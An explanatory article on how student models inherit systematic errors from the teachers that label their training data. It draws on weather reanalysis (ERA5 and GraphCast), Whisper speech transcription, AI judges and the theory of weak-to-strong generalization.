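# How learned models inherit the systematic errors of the systems that label their data

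## Where training targets come from and how they go wrong

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, engineers collect many inputs, pair each one with the output they want, and adjust the model until its own outputs come close. The desired output is called the *training target*, or *label*. For a model that forecasts temperature, the target might be a thermometer reading; for one that transcribes speech, it might be a transcript typed by a person. In many fields, though, the target comes from another computer system, such as a physics simulation, a reconstruction of past weather, an older neural network, or a language model acting as a judge. That system is the *teacher*, and the model that trains on its outputs is the *student*, even if the student is more capable. A student inherits some of its teacher's mistakes, but usually not all.

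### Why another system's output stands in for the truth

Google's *Datasets*, a page in the company's machine-learning course, distinguishes direct labels, which record exactly what the model should predict, from proxy labels, which record something close to it. For example, a shop that wants to predict who owns a bicycle may only have records of who bought one recently. A purchase is a decent proxy for ownership, but it gives the wrong label when the buyer gave the bicycle as a gift. Direct labels are often unavailable, but Google advises using them when they exist.

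Sometimes the measurements are too sparse. In *So, how much of the Earth's surface is covered by rain gauges?*, Kidd, Becker and colleagues added up the area of the openings of about 123,000 gauges and got about 3,000 square metres, less than half a football pitch. Only 1.6% of the Earth's surface lies within 10 km of a gauge in the main global archive, and less than 4% of the ocean lies within 100 km of one. A model that outputs rainfall for every point on a global grid also needs targets where there are no gauges.

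Cost is another reason. Human labelers must be paid, and because they make mistakes, several may have to label the same item. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) gives cost and scale as the reasons developers turned to AI judges, which they now use to build datasets and train models as well as to evaluate them. Other targets can't be measured at all. Nobody can measure the climate of 2090, for example, so AI climate models rely on projections from physical simulations. Strictly speaking, every measurement has this problem, and people use a reference that is good enough for their purpose. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the standard dictionary of measurement science, describes one traditional view in which the true value of a quantity is unique and in practice unknowable.

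### Four kinds of teacher

A physics simulation applies equations to starting conditions and a description of the setting to compute the state at later times. Error enters wherever the equations or the description simplify the world. For instance, mountains in a coarse atmospheric model are smoother than real ones. Because surface air pressure depends on altitude, the model repeatedly gets the pressure wrong in the same places. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) examined such an error in a hybrid model, which uses a learned component to correct a physics-based model. The researchers trained the learned component on estimates of the atmosphere's state made with the physics-based model alone. The hybrid's own estimates were just as vulnerable to the terrain-related pressure bias, and retraining did not help. Those estimates also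 drew on real observations, which evidently had not removed the bias either. A phenomenon that nobody has recognised is a worse case, because it will be missing from the simulation and, as *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) points out, a validation process built on the same knowledge could not detect the gap.

A weather reanalysis combines decades of observations with short forecasts from a single weather model to produce a gap-free record of the atmosphere. Most leading AI weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The forecasts can introduce errors. Where there are few stations, the reanalysis depends mostly on the weather model, and ERA5's rainfall comes from the model's physics, not from gauges. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) call the result a "model-of-a-model" dependency in *The Rise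 of AI in Weather and Climate Information*.

Observations can also introduce errors. In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) traced a recurring warm patch, roughly 1,000 km across and centred near Addis Ababa, to late reports from a cluster of Ethiopian weather stations. The stations often miss the 06:00 UTC report and send one at 09:00 UTC, local noon, instead. The scheme that produces ERA5's near-surface temperatures accepts reports up to three hours off and compares them with the forecast for 06:00, without adjusting for the time difference. Because the air is far warmer by noon, the mismatch usually exceeds 7.5 °C and a quality check rejects the report. Occasionally the mismatch is below that threshold, and the report raises the temperature of the whole region. This happened on about 7% of mornings in 2014–16. The error is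 always warm because the scheme prefers the later of two reports equally far from 06:00.

When the teacher is an earlier neural network, it labels the kind of input the student will have to handle, and the student trains on those labels. OpenAI's speech recogniser *Whisper large-v3* trained on 5 million hours of audio, 4 million of which were transcribed by its predecessor, Whisper large-v2. The labels contain errors wherever the older network is weak. *Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Li Liang and colleagues, 2025), a study of English speech in ten African accents, gives the example of a teacher that transcribes "said" as "side".

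An AI judge is a language model that takes a question, one or more answers and some criteria, and outputs a score or a preference. Its errors come from features of the text that are unrelated to quality. If swapping the order of two answers flips the judge's verdict, the verdict depended partly on position. Answer length and the exact wording of the judge's instructions have similar effects. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most existing pipelines nonetheless treat the judge's output as ground truth or apply only rough corrections.

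### Random error, systematic error and blind spots

JCGM defines error as the measured value minus a reference value, and distinguishes two types by how they behave over repeated measurements. *Random error* varies unpredictably and averages to about zero. *Systematic error*, or bias, stays constant or varies predictably. For labels, a repetition is another input of the same kind, so a label error is systematic if it recurs across inputs of that kind. More data of that kind will not remove it.

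The accuracy of a teacher's labels can be a poor guide to the accuracy of its student, because the pattern of the errors also matters. Suppose two thermometers give hourly readings in a place where the true temperature follows the same curve each day. Thermometer A's readings scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Thermometer B is perfect except at noon, when it reads exactly 1 °C high. B's readings are far more accurate overall, with a mean squared error over the day of 1/24, or about 0.04, against 1 for A. Now suppose a simple student predicts the temperature at each hour by averaging all past readings for that hour. After *N* days of A's readings, the student's expected squared error is 1/*N*. With B's readings it stays at 1/24 however many days are averaged, and all of that error is at noon. The two students are equally accurate on day 24. After a year, A's student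 is typically off by about 0.05 °C at any hour, while B's is still 1 °C too warm at noon.

Thermometer B also gives no sign that its noon readings are wrong. This makes noon a *blind spot*, a class of inputs on which the teacher is systematically wrong without any warning. If B had a light that came on at noon, the systematic error would be the same size, but anyone building a dataset could drop the noon readings.

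Real thermometers behave a little like B. Harrison and Burt (2024), in *Accuracy of daily extreme air temperatures*, compared a thermometer in a traditional louvred screen with a fan-ventilated one beside it for over 1,200 days. The median error in the daily maximum and minimum was no more than 0.06 °C, but in about 1% of cases the error exceeded 1 °C. The maxima that read too warm clustered on calm, sunny winter days, when a low sun heats the screen and too little wind carries the heat away. The median does not reveal this pattern. Wind records would help identify the suspect days, which cannot be picked out from the temperature record alone.

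A labelling system can give some indication of its errors, but only a weak one. ERA5 comes with an uncertainty estimate based on the spread of ten parallel runs. Using an AI forecast as a stand-in for the truth, Christensen and colleagues found that on the dates with the largest errors, the spread was 0.51 °C and the typical error was 3.0 °C. The spread was about 0.45 °C on the remaining dates, so it gave only a faint warning of the largest errors. Few developers of AI weather models use this estimate.

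### Inherited error and two look-alikes

*Inherited error* is the part of the teacher's systematic error that reappears in the trained student. Roughly, the student reproduces only the errors it can predict from its inputs. Whisper large-v3 makes 10 to 20% fewer errors than the model that produced most of its training transcripts, although another million hours of audio with labels from other sources may account for some of the improvement.

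Lin and colleagues give two examples of a student model inheriting its teacher's errors. After training on the teacher's transcripts, the student rendered "an audience member said later" as "audience will be a side later". The teacher also tended to add the words "full stop" to the ends of sentences, and the student did the same on a new recording. Before this training, the same model also got both test sentences wrong, but its errors did not include "side" or "full stop". Because the two examples were hand-picked, they show that such copying happens but not how often.

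Some of a student's errors come from poor fit rather than from its teacher. The student may fail to match its targets because it is too small, trained too briefly, or trained with an unsuitable objective. Mozaffari and colleagues note that minimising squared error pushes weather models toward the average of the possible outcomes, which produces blurry forecasts with the extremes smoothed away. Poor fit appears as a gap between the student's outputs and its targets.

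A student may also meet inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses the example of an image classifier that is confidently wrong about white dogs because its training pictures did not represent them. Correct labels on every training picture would not have helped. However, a gap in one model's training data can become a source of labeling errors for another model. If somebody later uses that classifier to label new photographs, it becomes a teacher with a blind spot for white dogs, which the next student can inherit.

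The cleanest way to separate these causes is to train the same student twice on the same inputs, once with the teacher's labels and once with correct ones. The errors that disappear with correct labels came from the teacher's labels. Lin and colleagues report that Whisper Tiny, the smallest model in its family, made 89.3 word errors per 100 words after training on a teacher's transcripts and 62.6 after training on human ones, averaged over the ten accents. About 27 of the errors per 100 words therefore came from the labels, and the other 63 would have occurred anyway. This split is rough, partly because the 27 include both random and systematic label errors. The result also reversed for Twi-accented speech, which had only 58 test recordings. There, the student made 59.4 errors per 100 words after training on the teacher's transcripts and 88.0 after training on human ones.

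*Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2025) reports a similar swap of training data in weather forecasting. The standard ERA5 record is known to be too cold in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006, and ECMWF has issued a corrected version. A model trained with the correction tended to forecast a stronger polar vortex, the belt of winter winds around the pole, than the same model trained on the standard record. Changing the labels did change the model's forecasts, but the sample was small, and the paper acknowledges that the switch may have introduced noise of its own.

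### Why a test labelled by the same teacher cannot show it

Correct labels for a second training run are usually just what is missing. The ordinary substitute is a test set, a batch of examples that developers hold back from training. This works well for poor fit, and for unfamiliar inputs if the test set contains some. It fails for inherited error when the same teacher labelled the test set, and the reason is simple arithmetic:

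student − truth = (student − teacher) + (teacher − truth)

A test against the teacher's labels measures only the first bracket, the difference between student and teacher. That difference is zero wherever the student has copied the teacher's error exactly, so the test counts the error as correct. If the test set is a held-back month of thermometer B's readings, the student with the false bump at noon gets a perfect score. A student that had somehow learned the true curve would be scored as one degree off at noon.

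GraphCast is a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on ERA5. When Christensen and colleagues scored its six-hour forecasts against ERA5, GraphCast appeared to be as much as 5 °C too cold over Ethiopia on certain mornings. They found no short-lived weather that GraphCast might have missed. Related temperature fields in ERA5 showed no corresponding jump, and ECMWF's own short forecasts resembled GraphCast's. The error was in ERA5, which was too warm on those mornings. The comparison revealed this only because GraphCast had largely not learned to reproduce the error.

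Models are nevertheless normally scored against the same source that supplied their training targets. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison project for AI weather and climate models, requires participants to train on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and then scores their models against ERA5, with 2015 to 2024 as unseen years. This sensibly holds every model to the same standard, and the project acknowledges ERA5's imperfections, including rainfall that observations constrain poorly. The ten unseen years test whether a model copes with new weather, but not whether ERA5 is accurate.

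Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured this problem for AI judges in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They used an AI judge called Umbrela to re-sort the results of search systems from a 2024 evaluation exercise, then scored the new rankings with both Umbrela and human assessors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 according to Umbrela but between 0.68 and 0.72 according to the human assessors. They did not train a student model, but the circularity is the same because Umbrela scored rankings it had helped produce. The re-sorting did improve the rankings by human standards, but it made Umbrela less reliable at comparing the systems. Umbrela disagreed with the humans about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems.

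Developers can also create this overlap unintentionally. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on the automated grading of reports, warns that it can arise when the system and its judge share an underlying language model or use similar prompts.

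## Which label errors a student copies and which it averages out

### The average label

The student of thermometer A averaged the random scatter away, while the student of thermometer B kept the false bump at noon. The same split appears whenever training minimises the mean squared difference between a student's outputs and its labels. For an input *x*, write the label as

label = *f*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + *ε*

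where *f*(*x*) is the true value, *b*(*x*) is the teacher's systematic error for inputs of that kind, and *ε* is random error. If the student outputs the value *s* for this input, its expected squared difference from the label is

(*s* − *f*(*x*) − *b*(*x*))² + variance of *ε*

The cross term is zero because *ε* averages to zero at every *x*. The student's output doesn't affect the variance, so training can only reduce the first term, which reaches zero at *s* = *f*(*x*) + *b*(*x*). A flexible student with enough data therefore learns the average label, which is the truth plus the systematic error. With fewer labels, some random error remains, as it did for thermometer A's student.

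A student that minimises the absolute difference learns the median label instead of the mean. A classifier learns how often each label occurs, which can make random errors matter even less. If a teacher picks the wrong one of two classes at random 30% of the time, the right class is still the more common label for every input, and a student that always chooses the more common label makes no mistakes. If the teacher is instead wrong on the same 30% of inputs every time, a fully flexible student copies every mistake.

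Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that when one model labels data for another, no random process corrupts the labels. The teacher is usually a fixed function of the input, so it gets the same inputs wrong every time. Strictly speaking, all of its error is then systematic, and a student that could fit any function would reproduce all of it. Yet students often do better than their teachers, so there must be some errors that they cannot fit or have not yet fitted.

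Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a crude teacher for film reviews and similar texts. It labels a text positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and skips everything else. A student that works from word counts can match these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on the two words, and then learn nothing else. A student that works from a pretrained network's numerical summary of the text cannot isolate the two words so easily. It made fewer mistakes than the rule on the texts the rule had labelled, and did reasonably well on those the rule had skipped. For such a student, a mistake that depends on one particular word acts much like random error and averages out over texts with similar meanings.

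### Absorbed and filtered error

A student limited to smooth curves can filter out most of thermometer B's 1 °C error at noon. Suppose that, instead of learning each hour separately, the student fits a constant plus a single 24-hour wave with adjustable height and timing. Such a curve can't reproduce a spike at noon. If the true temperature also follows a curve of this form, the best-fitting curve is only 0.125 °C too warm at noon, and its mean squared error over the day is 1/192, an eighth of the thermometer's 1/24.

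Thermometer C also has a mean squared error of 1/24, but it exaggerates the swing between day and night, reading up to 0.29 °C too warm by day and too cold by night. The student can fit an error of exactly this shape, so it copies all of it. Although the two thermometers are equally accurate, C's student has eight times the mean squared error of B's student.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a general rule for students whose possible functions form a linear space, meaning that any weighted sum of those functions is also one the student can produce. A neural network qualifies if training adjusts only its last layer. Under squared loss, such a student learns the function in its space that is closest to the teacher's labels.

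The teacher's error then splits into two parts. The *absorbed* part is the closest match to the error within the student's space, and the *filtered* part is whatever remains. The two parts are at right angles in the geometric sense (the average of their product is zero), so their mean squares add up as in Pythagoras' theorem:

teacher's error = absorbed error + filtered error

Here and below, "error" in a formula means mean squared error. The truth splits in the same way. Some of it may lie outside the student's space, and the mean square of that missing part is a *floor*, the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student's output is its best approximation of the truth plus the absorbed part of the teacher's error. The absorbed part lies inside the space and the missing truth lies outside it, so these two also add up:

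student's error = floor + absorbed error

The two formulas imply that the student has a lower error than its teacher exactly when the filtered error is larger than the floor. In the thermometer example, the floor was zero. If the true daily curve differed from a smooth wave by a mean square of 0.05, the student of thermometer B would have an error of about 0.055, higher than the thermometer's 0.042.

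The more accurate teacher can be the worse choice. Li and Cai construct two cases, each with a floor of 2 and two teachers whose errors are 8 and 2, for an average of 5. The cases differ only in which teacher's error falls inside the student's space.

| | Teacher's error | Absorbed | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, less accurate teacher | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Case 1, more accurate teacher | 2 | 2 | 4 |
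| **Case 1, average** | **5** | **1** | **3** |
| Case 2, less accurate teacher | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Case 2, more accurate teacher | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Case 2, average** | **5** | **4** | **6** |

On average, the student has less error than its teachers in case 1 and more in case 2. Within case 1, the teacher with four times the error produces the better student, because the student filters out all of that teacher's errors.

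Knowing more about the teachers' errors does not necessarily help predict the student's. Li and Cai prove that even when the sizes of the teachers' errors and the correlations between them are all known, the student's error can be anywhere from the floor to the floor plus the teacher's whole error. In a simulated group of teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed in all directions equally and 0.34 when they had more structure. All the paper's experiments are synthetic, and it leaves real teachers to future work, so it is unclear how often this matters in practice.

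A student copies its teacher's blind spot if the student could have represented what the teacher misses. Suppose a house's price depends on its floor area and its location, the two are uncorrelated, and the teacher uses only floor area. The teacher's labels are then uncorrelated with location, so a student that could have used both learns to ignore location because that best matches the labels. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the added error for linear models. This error is proportional to the part of the truth that the student can represent and the teacher cannot, and it remains even with infinite data.

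### Reading the gain from disagreement

The floor and the absorbed error both depend on the truth, which developers usually do not have. There is one convenient exception. If the student can represent the truth, the floor is zero, and the filtered error is just the difference between the teacher's labels and the student's outputs. Anyone can measure that difference without knowing a single true value. It follows that

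teacher's error − student's error = disagreement between teacher and student

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this disagreement the *misfit* and prove a broader version of the result. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a more capable student trained on a weaker teacher's labels outperforms that teacher. Their result requires only that the student's possible functions form a convex set, so that any average of two of them is also in the set. The gain is then at least as large as the misfit, and for a linear space the two are equal.

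The proof treats the teacher as a point outside the set, the truth as a point inside it, and the trained student as the point of the set closest to the teacher. If the angle at the student between the directions to the teacher and the truth were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher. Because the set is convex, that step would stay inside it, so the student would not have been the closest point. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from teacher to student and from student to truth.

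Other researchers have relaxed the conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, 2025) extend the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers. Xu, Yao and colleagues (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, 2025) remove the need for a convex set. They find that a gain is more likely when the student comes close to an average over possible teachers rather than to the particular teacher that labelled its data.

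The relation holds fairly well outside the proofs. Charikar and colleagues trained a pretrained chemistry model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using labels from eight much smaller models. Subtracting each misfit from the teacher's error gave predicted student errors between 0.90 and 1.20. The actual errors ran from 1.07 to 1.24, and the student with the lowest predicted error was also the best. Every student's error was higher than predicted, by 0.04 to 0.17. Some gap is expected when a student cannot represent the truth exactly and sees a limited number of labels. The calculation also requires some trusted labels to measure the teacher's true error.

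This result depends mainly on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. If the teacher is perfect and the student is too limited to match it, their disagreement instead measures how much accuracy the student has lost. Charikar and colleagues saw this when they swapped the roles of their small and large networks, which turned their plot of gain against misfit into its mirror image.

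A larger network does not guarantee that the assumption holds, either. In one simulation with the pretraining data cut from ten tasks of 2,000 examples to five tasks of 250, the eight-layer student had a worse internal representation of the problem than its two-layer teacher, and their disagreement again measured a loss. A developer who knows only that student and teacher disagree cannot tell whether the student has corrected the teacher or failed to learn from it.

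### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Comparing several teachers can reveal only the errors they don't share. Where two teachers give different labels, at least one must be wrong, but subtracting one label from the other cancels both the truth and any error the teachers have in common. For example, if every thermometer in a network reads 1 °C too warm at noon, their readings are identical to those of perfect thermometers in a place where noon is 1 °C warmer.

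Li and Cai prove this in general. If we add any function to the truth and subtract it from every teacher's error, the labels stay the same, and so does every student trained on them. Unlimited unlabelled data therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and neither can training more students on the teachers' labels.

They also show that the ambiguity can affect practical decisions. In their example, each input consists of three independent coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, and each flip is either +1 or −1. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. Two teachers produce these labels:

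teacher 1 = 2*u* + *z* + *v*

teacher 2 = −2*u* + *z* − *v*

The truth is *u*/2 + *v* in world A and −(*u*/2 + *v*) in world B. The labels and the students are the same in both worlds. One student learns 2*u* + *z* from teacher 1, and the other learns −2*u* + *z* from teacher 2. Because the flips are independent and each has a mean square of 1, the error is the sum of the squared coefficients. For instance, teacher 1 is off by 1.5*u* + *z* in world A, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25.

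| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of teacher 1's student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of teacher 2's student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best mix of the two teachers' labels | 5 to 3 | 3 to 5 |

With only teacher 1, it is better to use the teacher directly in world A and to train a student on it in world B. Any rule for making this choice from unlabelled data will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Unlabelled data can't identify the best mix of teachers either. An even mix is the safest option, with a student error of 2.25 in either world, compared with 2 for the best mix.

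Agreement between the teachers hides the term *z* most completely, because both include it and the truth does not. The student learns *z* however one averages the labels, and it accounts for half of the error that remains at the best mix. The other half is the floor, which exists because the student cannot use *v*. One cannot tell from the labels alone that *z* is a mistake, since they could be the same if *z* were part of the truth.

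Extra assumptions can narrow the ambiguity. If developers know that the student can represent the truth, they can infer the gain from the disagreement between a teacher and its student, as in the misfit result, but they still can't tell which teacher deserves more weight. When Li and Cai remove *v* from the truth in both worlds, the floor falls to zero, but the best mixes remain 5 to 3 and 3 to 5. Another long-standing approach estimates each teacher's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. This works if the teachers' errors are suitably independent, but unlabelled data cannot confirm that they are. Trusted labels can resolve the ambiguity because they provide information about the truth itself.

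### Training time and regularisation

Besides errors that it cannot represent, a student can avoid errors that it could represent but has not yet learned. Training usually works by gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters in many small steps that reduce the mismatch with the labels. A linear student that starts from zero learns strong patterns in fewer steps than weak ones, where a pattern's strength *λ* is how much the inputs vary along it. After training for a time *t*, the student has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−*λt*) of whatever the labels contain along that pattern.

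Suppose the truth lies along a pattern of strength 1 and the teacher's error along a pattern of strength 0.01. At *t* = 5 the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the error. At *t* = 500 it has learned more than 99% of both and is hardly better than its teacher. Stopping early helps because the truth lies along the stronger pattern. If the error lay along the stronger pattern instead, the student would learn the error first, and stopping early would make the student worse.

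Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for students that train on one random example at a time. The student copies the teacher's error one for one along patterns it has already learned, and in heavily reduced form along the others. In their simulations, the student performs best partway through training. Their guarantee that a student can outperform its teacher assumes that both models can represent the truth and that the truth involves only a few patterns. In that setting, the student removes errors caused by the teacher's limited training, but it does not recover something like the missing location in the house-price example.

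How much a student improves on its teacher can depend heavily on when the student's training stops. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that a wider network is a stronger one. For a simple class of targets, and under a technical assumption about the random features, the student's error can shrink with the square of the teacher's if training stops at the right time. Reducing the teacher's error to a tenth then reduces the student's to about a hundredth. Other stopping times give a smaller improvement or none.

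*Regularisation* has an effect similar to that of stopping training early. Ridge regression, its simplest form, adds a penalty for large parameters, which holds back weak patterns more than strong ones. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a teacher and a student that both use ridge regression. The student can beat the teacher only if the teacher's penalty was too small, so that the teacher fitted some of the noise in its own training data. If the teacher's penalty was at or above its best value, no penalty on the student helps. An overpenalised teacher's labels already lie too close to zero, and the student can only shrink them further.

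A small penalty on the teacher is not always enough either. When the student has fewer training examples than input dimensions, its own penalty must fall within a certain range, and in some settings no value works. Moniri and Hassani do find that a student can improve on a perfectly tuned teacher if the student's penalty varies by direction in a way that suits the task.

Shrinkage also adds a cross term to the formula for the student's error, between the teacher's error and the student's own tendency to undershoot, and the two can cancel. In an example from Li and Cai, the true value is 1 and the student always learns half of the label. A teacher that outputs 2 produces a student that is exactly right, while a perfect teacher produces a student that outputs 0.5. The first student is right because its own error offsets the teacher's, not because it filtered the teacher's error out, so correcting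 the teacher would make it worse. Li and Cai prove that the cross term vanishes for every possible truth and error only if the student takes the closest function in its space, with no shrinkage.

### Students that are not linear

The formulas for the floor and the absorbed error apply to squared loss and to students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. Training only the last layer of a network meets these conditions if the stopping time and penalty do not depend on the labels. *Fine-tuning*, in which developers continue to train a pretrained network on a new task, often changes all the layers, and the formulas then apply only as far as a linear approximation is accurate. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that such an approximation roughly describes the fine-tuning of large language models. Moniri and Hassani are more doubtful, because experiments with language models have found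 substantially larger gains from updating the whole network than from updating only the last layer.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student can sometimes learn something its teacher cannot represent. The inputs contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both, together with noise. The teacher is a linear network that can use only the easy signal, so it labels correctly when that signal is present and otherwise guesses. The student is a nonlinear network that can use both. It learns how the hard signal relates to the label from correctly labelled examples that contain both signals, and can then classify inputs that contain only the hard signal. In the house-price example, location had no such link to the labels.

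With plenty of data, this student at some point in training gives the true answer for every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled. In a simulation with 20,000 training examples and a teacher that was 85.1% accurate, the student became almost perfect and then got worse as training continued. Oh and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that once the student fits the correct labels well, the wrong ones dominate further training.

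A student can also outperform its teacher without early stopping. With 2,000 examples, the student fitted the teacher's labels and still ended up more accurate than the teacher. With 75, it fitted them all and did about as well as the teacher. In a test on altered images of handwritten digits, the student's gain over the teacher rose from −1.4 percentage points with 500 examples to +2.4 with 1,000, then fell to +0.7 with 2,500. Repeated runs varied by one to four points, so the evidence for this pattern is weak.

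Lang and colleagues describe when a student can correct its teacher's mistakes in terms of neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same sentence. If a mislabelled input has many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student tends to give neighbours the same label, it cannot fit the mistake without getting some of the neighbours wrong. Scattered mistakes are therefore the easiest to correct. If the teacher mislabels an entire neighbourhood, this correction does not happen, because the student can fit the wrong labels without getting any correctly labelled neighbours wrong.

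Pretraining can teach a student what its teacher's labels lack. Moniri and Hassani analyse a task with an easy component specific to that task and a hard component shared by many tasks. A student that learned the hard component in pretraining can learn the easy one from its teacher and retain the hard one, even if the teacher never learned the hard component. But their proof covers only a single step of gradient descent on the networks' first layers, which leaves little opportunity for the teacher's labels to overwrite what the student learned in pretraining.

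Longer training gives a student more opportunity to copy its teacher's errors. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for classifiers that the gap between the student's error and the teacher's is at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. The bound also covers nonlinear students. Training on the teacher's labels reduces that disagreement, so it also limits how far the student can improve on the teacher. In their tests with language models, longer training pulled the students' accuracy towards the teacher's, and the largest GPT-2 model eventually became less accurate than the smallest one, which had labelled its data.

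## Weather models trained on reanalysis

A learned model should copy the label errors it can predict from its inputs and average out the rest. Weather forecasting can test this on real data, because most learned weather models are trained mainly on the same reanalysis, ERA5, and thousands of stations record the actual weather. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten such models, all trained mainly on ERA5. ERA5 takes in many of the stations' reports, so the stations are not a fully independent check on the models, but they are much more independent than ERA5 itself.

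### How ERA5 is made

*Data assimilation* combines short forecasts with observations. For ERA5, ECMWF used a 2016 version of its physics-based weather model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

Christensen and colleagues describe how the system works through the record in 12-hour windows. The first guess for each window, called the *background*, is a short forecast from the previous window. A method called 4D-Var then adjusts this guess to fit the observations made during the window, giving more weight to whichever of the two is expected to have the smaller error. The adjusted state, called the *analysis*, is the starting point for the next forecast. The system took in about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and about 24 million in 2019.

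ERA5's grid spacing is 31 km, so each value stands for the average over a box about that wide. Mountains, coasts and storm centres narrower than the box are smoothed or missing.

A separate, simpler scheme corrects the temperature two metres above the ground. The IFS computes this temperature by interpolating between the ground and its lowest layer of air, and 4D-Var does not correct it directly. Every six hours, the scheme calculates the difference between each station's report and the background, after allowing for any difference in altitude. It then corrects each grid point by a weighted sum of the differences at the 50 nearest stations.

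The weights are based on a typical error of 1.5 °C in the background and 2 °C in a station report. For a single isolated station, the standard formula gives a weight of 1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 0.36, so a report 7 °C above the background would raise the analysed temperature there by about 2.5 °C. Several neighbouring stations with the same discrepancy would raise it further, because the formula treats their errors as independent. If the stations actually share an error, including more of them makes the analysis worse.

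### How an emulator learns from it

An *emulator* is a learned model trained to reproduce the output of a simulation or reanalysis. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. It is trained to match the ERA5 reanalysis for that time. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its output as the next input and repeats the step, which is called a *rollout*. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that ten-day forecasts made this way take under a minute and beat the best conventional single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures.

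Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 to minimise the mean squared difference between its forecasts, up to three days ahead, and ERA5. The loss gives two-metre temperature as much weight as it gives a variable such as air temperature across all 37 atmospheric levels combined. Two-metre temperature, which 4D-Var does not produce, is therefore the most heavily weighted field.

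ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, is trained in two stages, which Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*. It first learns single six-hour steps from ERA5, then trains on ECMWF's operational analyses, the estimates that ECMWF makes each day to start its real forecasts, with rollouts that lengthen from 12 to 72 hours. The operational analyses come from newer versions of the IFS and now have a grid spacing of about 9 km, so they contain detail that ERA5 lacks. But both datasets come from the same family of models and can share its errors.

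Neither training procedure compares a forecast with a station reading, although a few newer models learn to forecast directly from observations. Most emulators also depend on an analysis after training, because each forecast starts from one.

### Scores against ERA5 and against stations

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, tested seven learned models over India, scoring their 2022 forecasts of near-surface temperature and wind against ERA5 and 458 weather stations. Errors were 15 to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Each model scored best against data it had been trained to reproduce. Six of the seven were closest to ERA5, at least for forecasts up to a day ahead. The seventh, Microsoft's Aurora, had also trained on weather forecasts and climate simulations, and was closest to HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Beyond one day, GraphCast was also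 closer to HRES, probably because this version had trained further on HRES data.

Three of the models, GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast, also predict rainfall. Their day-ahead forecasts followed the national total well through the monsoon, though they were slightly wetter than the gauges. The errors were clearer in the distribution of daily amounts. In 2024 all three models produced more light rain and less moderate and heavy rain than the gauges recorded, while their distributions agreed closely with ERA5's. The forecasts also correlated better with ERA5 than with the gauges. ERA5 uses no rain-gauge data from India, so the models had evidently learned the rainfall of the IFS, including its excess of light rain.

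Gupta and colleagues caution that the gauges have errors too. Strong winds, splashing and differences in gauge design can make a gauge read low, and the network is too sparse in places. They think these problems are the most likely reason the models appear to predict too much rain. But the problems cannot explain why the models predict too little heavy rain, because if the gauges miss some of the rain in a downpour, the true shortfall is larger than measured. GraphCast underestimated the heaviest rain more than AIFS did, so ERA5 is not the only cause.

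### A grid box is not a point

Part of the gap between the two scores would exist even if ERA5 were perfect. A station measures one spot, and the average over a 31 km box will usually differ from it. If this mismatch is unrelated to the forecast's own error, the mean squares add:

(error against stations)² ≈ (error against ERA5)² + (difference between ERA5 and stations)²

By this formula, a forecast's error is 15% larger against stations than against ERA5 if ERA5 and the stations differ by a little over half the forecast's error against ERA5. It is 45% larger if they differ by about as much as that error. Differences of either size are plausible for short forecasts in hilly country, so the headline figure from India does not by itself show that ERA5 is biased.

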